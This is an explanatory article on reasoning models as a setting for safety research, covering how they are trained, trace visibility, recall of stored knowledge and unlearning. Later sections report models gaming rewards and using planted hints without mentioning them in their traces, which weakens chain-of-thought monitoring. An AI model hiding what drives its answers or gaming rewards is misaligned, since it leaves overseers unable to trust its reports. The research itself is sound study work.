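# Reasoning models and their chains of thought as a distinct setting for safety research

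## What a reasoning model is and how it differs from an instruction-tuned model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives its answer. Developers train the model to do this, so users do not have to ask for it. Much of the research starts from o1, which OpenAI released in an early version in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. Papers often call these models "large reasoning models", or LRMs.

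An instruction-tuned model, the older kind of chatbot, is trained to follow requests and reply directly. A reasoning model writes text of its own before it answers, anywhere from a few sentences to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). That text can contain things the answer does not, such as a private name, a dangerous method, or a fact that somebody has tried to remove from the model. Safety researchers have therefore had to study reasoning models separately, and methods built for direct answers do not always work on them.

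### One question, two outputs

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless arithmetic question. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of those are blue, so how many blue golf balls does the juggler have? An instruction-tuned model might just reply "The answer is 4." A reasoning model would first write something like "Half of 16 is 8, so 8 golf balls. Wait, half of the golf balls, not half of all the balls. Half of 8 is 4," and then reply that there are 4.

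*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses x for the question, r for the reasoning trace and y for the final answer. The model has learned to write an opening and a closing think tag. The trace is the text between them, and the final answer is everything after the closing tag. Because this definition depends on position rather than content, any working after the closing tag is part of y. In one sample output in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its model, the question is "what is 1 plus 2". The trace reaches 3 in a few short sentences, and the final answer then works through the same sum again, step by step, for the reader.

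The probability of a given answer follows from summing over traces:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes trace r given question x, and p(y | x, r) is the probability of answer y given both the question and that trace. The sum is over every trace the model could write. There are far too many to list, so in practice the software samples one trace and then an answer that follows it. For a model that always answers directly, only the empty trace has nonzero probability, so the sum reduces to a single term.

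Suppose that the model halves twice in 90% of its traces for the juggler question and stops after the first halving in the other 10%, and that its answer always matches the last number in the trace. Then 90% of its answers are 4. Because the answer depends on text the model wrote for itself, anything that shifts the mix of traces will shift the answers, even if the step from trace to answer doesn't change.

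The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds however strongly the answer depends on the trace. It would hold even for a model whose answers ignored its traces, where p(y | x, r) would be the same for every r. Researchers study empirically how closely the trace reflects the computation behind the answer, a property they call faithfulness.

A reasoning model also produces both a trace and an answer, and either can be unsafe. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) tested the DeepSeek-R1 family of models on StrongREJECT, a set of requests that violate usage policies, and used an automated classifier, Llama-Guard, to grade traces and answers separately. Both were safe in 41.1% of responses and both unsafe in 34.8%. In another 22.4%, an unsafe trace preceded a safe answer, while the reverse happened in only 1.7%. More than a third of the safe answers therefore followed an unsafe trace.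 The proportion was about one in seven on WildJailbreak, a second set whose prompts use tactics drawn from real users' conversations. Llama-Guard matched human labels 88.2% of the time in a pilot on whole responses, so these percentages are approximate, but grading error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 22.4% and 1.7%.

In a reasoning model, machine unlearning also has to cover two outputs instead of one. Unlearning means changing a trained model, without retraining it from scratch, so that chosen information no longer influences it. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) defines the task for a reasoning model as erasing that information from both the trace and the answer.

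### How developers make one

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, and they named this chain-of-thought prompting. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two common versions. In the few-shot version, the user puts a solved example before the real question (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so 5 + 6 = 11), and the model follows the pattern. In the zero-shot version, the user just adds "Let's think step by step." Neither version changes the model's weights, and the intermediate steps appear in the ordinary reply.

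OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering. In this process, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rewards each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved on average 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose with more training and when the model used more computation on each question. OpenAI described these results in some detail but disclosed very little about the training method.

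DeepSeek published how it trained its reasoning models. It first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from a base model that had learned only to continue text, skipping the usual stage of imitating approved examples. The reward came entirely from two equally weighted rules. An accuracy rule compared the final answer with a known solution or ran submitted code against test cases, and a format rule checked that the working was inside think tags. This method only suits problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

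The update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares attempts at the same question with one another. For each question the model samples 16 outputs, each of them a trace plus an answer, and output i receives a reward R_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 outputs are right and score 1, the rest score 0, and all of them pass the format check, so that check doesn't affect the advantages. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping term limits how strongly one update can push these probabilities, and a small penalty keeps the model near a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed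 every 400 steps. If all 16 outputs are right, or all are wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second trained network to estimate how well an attempt should have gone, whereas GRPO uses the group average.

No part of this reward depends on the content of the trace. Training still changes the trace, because the advantage applies to the whole output, including the trace. A trace that reaches the right number through a bad step is reinforced as much as a correct derivation. R1-Zero's reasoning is unsupervised in the sense that training shapes it heavily without evaluating it. Over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and at one point the word "wait" abruptly became much more common in them. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes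 mixed English and Chinese.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as the main reason for avoiding learned reward models of any kind on reasoning tasks, including those that score individual steps. Over a long training run, the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces how the project developed, adds that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Other groups mostly did the same, and nearly every replication tabulated in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rewards only accuracy and format.

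The R1 that DeepSeek released went through more stages, and several of them do act on the trace.

| Stage | What the training signal covers | What happens to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | Correct final answer, tags in place | Nothing scores its content |
| R1, opening fine-tuning | Imitation of a few thousand edited outputs | The model copies traces that people and another model rewrote |
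| R1, first reinforcement learning | As for R1-Zero, plus share of words in the target language | The rules score its language and not its logic |
| R1, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | Imitation of filtered outputs | The model copies it, after filters for correct answers and readable traces |
| R1, second reinforcement learning: helpfulness | Final answer only | The helpfulness score ignores it |
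| R1, second reinforcement learning: harmlessness | Trace and answer together | A safety model scores it |
| Distillation into smaller models | Imitation of a larger model's outputs | The smaller model copies it |

The harmlessness row marks a real difference between developers. DeepSeek let a safety score act on the trace. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought, because it wanted the text to stay unaltered for monitoring. (The same announcement describes teaching o1 its safety rules by integrating them into the chain of thought. The two statements sit awkwardly together, though a developer can teach a model to consult rules without rewarding the trace for looking compliant.)

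R1's initial fine-tuning shaped the style of its reasoning traces, which matters to anyone who reads them as a record of thinking. For this stage, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, then used another model to rewrite more in the same style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no first-person pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation as mainly product-driven and acknowledges that the style may create unwarranted trust among users.

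Distillation here means fine-tuning a smaller model on the traces and answers of a larger one. The smaller model learns without any reward, by reproducing the larger model's text token by token. The trace therefore receives as much direct supervision as the answer, and the smaller model picks up the habits in the larger model's traces along with its skill. DeepSeek's distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and start from the open Qwen and Llama models. Much safety research uses them because they take little compute to run and their traces are visible. Jiang and colleagues included them as six of the twelve models they tested, and Wang and colleagues used the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions in their unlearning experiments.

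### Controls on thinking

Commercial services let customers adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI's current developer guide lists the settings "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though each model accepts only some of them. Within a setting, the length of the reasoning still varies with the task, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. An effort setting shifts p(r | x) towards shorter or longer traces but does not determine which trace the model produces.

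A token budget is a cruder control. OpenAI's output limit counts the trace and the answer together, so a long trace can reach the limit before any answer appears, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI's guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. Vercel, a cloud company whose gateway gives access to models from several makers, also offers a budget for thinking tokens alone, but customers cannot combine it with an effort setting.

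Researchers working with open models can intervene more directly, because they control how the output begins. Jiang and colleagues define three such methods. ZeroThink starts the response with an empty trace, an opening tag followed immediately by a closing one, so that the model goes straight to the answer. LessThink starts the response with one sentence saying that the request needs little thought. MoreThink lengthens the trace. Whenever the model is about to close it, the software removes the closing tag and may insert a word such as "Wait", until it has done so ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens. All three methods made the R1 models' responses safer than the default did, ZeroThink most of all, which is some evidence that the trace affects what comes after it. Later work still uses ZeroThink and LessThink for comparison, for instance *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is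 Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026).

ZeroThink fixes the trace r as empty and samples the answer y from p(y | x, r), but the weights are still those of a reasoning model, trained with a trace nearly always preceding the answer. A ZeroThink result is therefore evidence about a reasoning model in an unusual condition, and weaker evidence about how the same base model would behave after ordinary instruction tuning.

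### Raw, summarised and withheld traces

Users receive reasoning traces in one of three forms: raw, summarized or encrypted. DeepSeek-R1 returns the raw trace along with the answer, and anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read every token. For o1, OpenAI showed a model-written summary and withheld the original for reasons that included monitoring and competitive advantage. Vercel still documents an option for requesting reasoning summaries from OpenAI's models. Customers of OpenAI's API never see the raw text, but they pay for the hidden tokens and can receive an encrypted copy to send back with the next request, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

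A missing trace is poor evidence that a model did not reason. Vercel says that its setting for leaving reasoning out of the response does not turn the reasoning off. Jiang and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their tests because they could not see the traces, and anyone else outside the company who wants to grade raw traces faces the same obstacle. Public knowledge of raw traces comes mostly from models whose makers display them.

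Newer products don't always follow the pattern of one question, one trace and one answer. Some of OpenAI's models write several passages of reasoning within a response, including between calls to outside tools. The GPT-5.6 family also receives available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation as input by default, whereas previous models dropped it. Reasoning that appeared only in a hidden trace can now influence a reply several turns later.

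### Is the difference one of degree?

One can fairly object to treating reasoning models as a separate kind of system. When o1 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison suggested in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that such models could be seen as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompt. The survey by Wang and colleagues finds no obvious structural difference between chat models and reasoning models, apart from latent reasoning models, which do part of their reasoning without writing it as words. An instruction-tuned model will also show its working on the juggler question if asked.

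Interpretability research partly supports the objection. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce reasoning models by steering their base models. They sorted the sentences of each model's traces into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result or backtracking, and for each type found a direction in the base model's internal activity that induces it. They then ran both models together as the base model generated text. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add. For four reasoning models produced from base models by reinforcement learning alone, this recovered roughly 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on mathematics tests, while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered 11%. They conclude that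 reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

The 76% figure calls for some caution. The base model never works alone in this set-up, since the reasoning model supplies information at every token about whether to intervene. All four reinforcement-learning models belong to one research family, Open-Reasoner-Zero. QwQ-32B, which had fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations before reinforcement learning, recovered only about 20%. The released R1 also had both kinds of training, so "learns when" may describe R1-Zero better than it describes the models people use. If the difference between the two training methods is real, safety findings on distilled models may not carry over to models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

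Hybrid models strengthen the objection, because "reasoning model" and "instruction-tuned model" then describe two states of the same weights. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) treats thinking and not thinking as two modes of one model, each with its own distribution over answers, and trains the model to choose the mode with the higher expected usefulness for each question.

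OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off in some of its current models, but not in the strongest ones. Its developer guide discusses running GPT-5.5 with reasoning effort set to "none", and its notes on GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its cheaper models, list the same setting. The page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists settings from "low" to "max", and a request for "none" returns an error, as it does with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. This does not seem to be unique to OpenAI, since Vercel warns in general terms that reasoning cannot be disabled for some models on its gateway.

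The objection is right about architecture and may be largely right about where the abilities come from, but it applies less to where the working appears. When a user prompts an instruction-tuned model to reason, the steps appear in the reply y, where the user can read them and where any training on reply quality has scored them. In a reasoning model, most of the working is in the reasoning r, which some of the training rewards did not score and which the user may never see. In a hybrid model, this difference depends on whether reasoning is on. A developer who shows that a hybrid no longer states some fact with reasoning off still has to run the same test with reasoning on, at both low and high effort. GPT-6 Astra can only be tested with reasoning on, because its reasoning can't be turned off.

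## How reasoning changes the use of knowledge stored in the weights

A hybrid model uses the same weights whether reasoning is on or off. Suppose it reliably answers a factual question in one mode but fails in the other, with no search tool and nothing useful in the prompt. The information needed for the right answer must be in the weights in both cases, so the modes differ in whether the model can retrieve it.

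A language model can draw on information in three places. Its weights hold parametric knowledge, spread over billions of numbers rather than listed as facts. The prompt holds what the user or developer supplied. The reasoning trace holds what the model has written so far about the question. The model reads both the prompt and the trace through attention, the mechanism that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. When a model writes "Ana works for Belcor" in its trace, it copies a fact from the weights into text that it can reread.

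The trace is a fairly literal working memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs in which a language model simulates a general-purpose computer by recording the machine's state and tape contents in the tokens it writes. In practice this memory is fallible, because a model can write something false and then build on it.

### Why writing adds steps

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Layer 20 can use the results of layer 19 but cannot send anything back to layer 5 in the same pass, so a calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to fit within the stack. Once the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use the whole stack again. In a 60-layer model, a chain of dependent operations can run through 60 layers before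 the model writes its first token, and through roughly 60,000 by the time it has written 1,000.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this precise. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called AC0. These are, roughly, the problems that a logic circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input gets. With T(n) written steps on an input of length n, the picture changes:

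SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n)]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with T(n) logic gates can solve. The right side is the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve by writing T(n) tokens, provided that its internal vectors grow in proportion to log n. One can picture each token as recording the output of one gate for later tokens to read. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

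These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that it is unclear how tightly they constrain a model with more than a hundred layers. The practical effect is easiest to see on problems that are hard to parallelize, such as repeatedly squaring a number, where *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* found dramatic gains from written steps, especially in shallow models. Looking up two facts in a row is far less demanding and should fit comfortably within a modern model's layers, yet models often fail at it.

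### Two facts in a row

Suppose a model's weights hold two facts: Ana works for Belcor, and Belcor is headquartered in Lyon. A user asks, "In which city is Ana's employer headquartered?" Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Belcor the bridge.

If the model has to answer immediately, it must identify Belcor somewhere in its middle layers and then use the remaining layers to look up the city from Belcor. This can fail if the model stores Belcor's location in earlier layers, which the computation has already passed. It can also fail if the internal signal for Belcor can make the model say "Belcor" but can't start the second lookup.

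With a reasoning trace, the model first writes "Ana works for Belcor." Belcor is then part of the text and enters at the first layer, so neither problem arises, and finding the city is no harder than if the user had asked where Belcor is.

Balesni and colleagues tested this with invented facts. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 chains of the form "X's spouse is Y, and Y was born in Z". For 450 chains, the training data also included two-hop questions ("Where was X's spouse born?") with their answers. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions. All four models did well when they could write out the steps, but none beat chance when they had to answer directly, although they had learned the individual facts. In a second version, only the first fact was invented ("Nadia's favourite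 programming language is Scala"), and the model knew the second from pretraining (who created Scala). Accuracy on direct answers then rose clearly above chance.

Models can sometimes use shortcuts to answer multi-hop questions about real facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer without finding the year, so the paper excludes questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, instead built questions from unlikely pairings, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic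 number of rubidium.

Other experiments vary where the facts are. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, switched reasoning off in open models and first confirmed that each model knew every fact in a chain. They then asked a question that combined the facts, once with the model answering from memory and once with the facts in the prompt, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave a simpler puzzle to 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked about one of the other three. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used fine-tuning to change one fact about a real entity, such as a person's citizenship, and then asked questions that depended on the new fact.

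| Test, with no written steps | Where the facts are | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, both facts invented | Weights | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, one invented and one natural | Weights | About 20% |
| Shi, one fact changed by fine-tuning | Weights | About 30% |
| Shi, same chains with the original facts | Weights | Just over 50% |
| Detkov and colleagues, real facts | Weights | 37–64% |
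| Detkov and colleagues, invented names | Prompt | 100% |
| *Physics of Language Models*, birth years | Prompt | No reliable gain over guessing (33.3%) |
| Greenblatt, GPT-4 | Weights | 9.7% |
| Greenblatt, Claude Opus 4 | Weights | 31% |
| Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro | Weights | 60% |

The two rows from Detkov and colleagues come closest to explaining why a trace helps. The models combine two facts perfectly when both are in the prompt, but succeed on only about half of the questions when they have to recall the facts from memory. Once a model writes a fact into its trace, it can use that fact as it would one in the prompt. Accuracy still falls as chains get longer, even with every fact in the prompt. At six hops Kimi, the best of the three models in that test, answered only 29% correctly, so long chains need written steps too. The birth-year result suggests that models learn to combine facts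 from the prompt only with enough size or training, since the models that scored 100% are far larger.

Models combine invented facts so much less accurately than natural ones that the order of storage cannot be the main problem. If a model stored facts at random depths, half of all chains would be in the right order and accuracy should be near 50%, but it is at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts only into the lower layers and the second facts only into the layers above, and the models still failed. They proposed that the models fail because fine-tuning teaches them to output the bridge, whereas the second lookup needs the bridge as an input.

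Shi tested that idea by intervening inside fine-tuned models. At the point in the question where the bridge should appear, Shi replaced the model's internal state with the state that the original model has when it reads the entity's name in a plain sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%, slightly above the unaltered model's accuracy on the same style of question about its own facts. The second lookup was intact but had been getting the wrong input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reached a compatible conclusion with a small 8-layer transformer trained from scratch. Its upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, not to look anything up. Passing the results through the same layers a second time largely fixed the problem without the model writing out any steps.

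The newest models in the table rely less on the trace than GPT-4 did for questions with few hops. Greenblatt's figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which raised their scores. Without the filler, they scored 17% and 46%, respectively. The Gemini figure is also the least reliable, because that model's reasoning can't be turned off and Greenblatt had to suppress it by starting the reply for the model. The rise from GPT-4 is still large, and guessing would score below 5%. No model in the test did much better than chance at four hops.

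### Recalling a single fact

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning can help models recall facts even when a question has no steps to work through, such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" They asked three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, 2,000 factual questions each with reasoning on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models produced at least one right answer to more of the questions, in some cases nearly twice as many. The sample contained few multi-step questions, but these didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

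*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found the same effect by comparing normal traces with empty ones, the method that the previous section called ZeroThink. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with an empty trace and 60.1% with a normal one. A 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model gained only 0.9 points. As with any ZeroThink result, some of GPT-OSS-20B's gain may arise because an empty trace is an unusual condition for the model.

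Gekhman and colleagues allowed for that objection when they looked for the cause. One possible cause was the extra computation from generating more tokens, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer from there. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, a set of template questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

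This effect differs from the one in the serial argument above, although Gekhman and colleagues describe it as a way past the depth limit. The experimenters fix the filler in advance, so nothing the model works out in its top layers feeds back into its bottom layers. Filler, like Greenblatt's counting, gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

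Filler text never helped as much as a real trace, which points to a second mechanism. Traces on factual questions mostly contain related facts, candidate answers and plans for searches that the model can't run. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts, removed statements that tied the answer to the question, and gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked better than meaningless text of similar length. In the Nepal example, the model answered incorrectly without reasoning but named the right king when given a list of his nine predecessors. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. The filter could leave in other mentions of the answer, so some lists may have helped by narrowing the possible answers.

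A drawback of priming is that the model may invent the facts it primes itself with. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace against web search. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, against 32.2% of traces with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the raw gap overstates the harm. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since the same missing knowledge could produce both.

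Several studies in the survey by Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, including on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. This seems to contradict the findings above, but many of those studies compared models with different training, while Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same weights. A model that declines fewer questions can also give both more right answers and more wrong ones, and some of the surveyed studies found that reasoning models are worse at declining questions that have no answer.

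### What reinforcement learning adds

Training is another way to make stored knowledge easier to reach, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does anything more than that. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

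Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its average score is 2% with one attempt per problem and 87% with 100. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, the trained model scores 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 100, because it never solves the second problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports similar behavior in real models. Across several model families, sizes and training algorithms, the trained models often did better at small k, but the base models caught up or overtook them at large k. The paper concludes that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base models, and that training had put some problems out of reach. The GRPO rule from the previous section may explain this, since a model learns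 nothing from a problem that it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard training but argues that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum, an ordering of the training problems, can teach a model to solve problems that the base model cannot. It proposes testing this by checking whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same large number of attempts.

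Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. A base model that catches up at very large k may therefore not have found a valid solution. Pass@k can also understate large practical changes. Raising a success rate from 2% to 90% may add no new ability by this measure, but it matters a great deal to anyone who asks only once, including someone asking for help with something dangerous.

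Gekhman and colleagues found gains that persisted or grew at large k. This does not refute the research on reinforcement learning, which typically compares a trained model with a base model that also writes out its steps. Gekhman and colleagues instead compared the same model with and without written steps. It can be true both that writing extends what a model can reach and that reinforcement learning makes it write useful things by default.

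The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning makes plain facts already stored in the weights easier to access, rather than adding new ones. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the answer and its format. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on unseen TriviaQA questions, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches, and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, which asks multi-hop questions. The model is unlikely to have learned the facts needed for these questions from rewards on different ones. A model can learn a new date from a right-or-wrong reward only if it first happens to guess the date. The traces grew only slightly, from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and often just reached the right answer sooner. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches new methods of solving problems, because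 a model can combine familiar steps in an order it has never used before.

Distillation works differently because it trains the student model directly on every name, number and procedure in the teacher's trace, including those the student could not have produced. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that distillation adds new abilities. The new knowledge has to come from a teacher that knows more than the student. When Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own successful traces, TriviaQA accuracy rose only to 63.8%. If facts learned through distillation behave like the fine-tuned facts in the two-hop experiments, a student may be able to repeat them before it can combine them without writing out the steps.

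### What a direct question misses

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a model stores but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they turned reasoning off, showed the model the original passage up to the crucial word, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction (where did Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

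The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one success out of two, but counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The distinction still seems real, because in models with trained reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had apparently not stored.

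Models had the most trouble directly recalling stored facts that were obscure or asked about in reverse. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts on reversed questions and 82.9% in the original direction. Reasoning cut that gap from 9 points to 2. When given multiple-choice options, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions.

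A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. This matters for safety because the details people want a model to forget, such as a private individual's address, are often obscure. To find out what the weights still hold, an evaluator has to ask with reasoning on, sample many answers, reverse the question, offer options and supply the original context. The evaluator must also consider whether the model could rebuild the fact from others. Even recall with reasoning on gives only a lower bound on what the weights hold, since the strongest models in the study by Calderon and colleagues still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts that way.

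## How far the written reasoning shows what the model computes

A reasoning trace can contain facts that the answer leaves out, so it is a natural place to look for knowledge that direct questions don't elicit. But the trace may not show how the model got its answer, because training rewards traces that lead to right answers, and a trace can do that without accurately describing the model's computation.

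Some answers clearly depend on the trace. When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers by writing out the partial products, changing one digit in the trace will usually change the total. In the earlier notation, p(y | x, r) then varies greatly with the trace r. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model may write a paragraph first, but it already has the answer and would say Paris after any paragraph or none.

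Many traces show only some of the causes of a model's answer. Suppose a chemistry question comes with a stray note giving the answer as C. The model works through the chemistry, leans towards C at each doubtful point because of the note, and never mentions the note. Its answer depends on the trace, since different steps would have led to a different answer, but the trace omits the note's influence. A test of whether an answer depends on the trace may therefore not show whether the trace is complete.

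### Planting a hint

In the most widely used test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the hint moved the model to the hinted option, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this approach before reasoning models existed. In one version, the options in the prompt's worked examples were reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

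Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or an answer visible in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers made mentions more frequent at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

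Later versions of the test found higher rates of disclosure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to do some calculation to get the answer from them. The models nearly always wrote that calculation down.

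METR's result fits the explanation of why writing helps. A model can copy "C" from a note without any working, so it can use the note without writing about it, but a hint that requires several dependent steps is hard to use without writing them out. The low scores in Anthropic's study therefore show that traces often omit influences that take little computation to use. The scores are weak evidence about behaviour that takes a lot of planning, and they don't mean that three quarters of what a model writes is false.

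Influences that take little computation matter most when checking what a model remembers. Recalling a stored address takes one lookup, so it is more like the simple hints than METR's complicated ones. If the address appears in a trace, that proves the model can produce it, but its absence is very weak evidence that the model can't.

### Cutting and editing the trace

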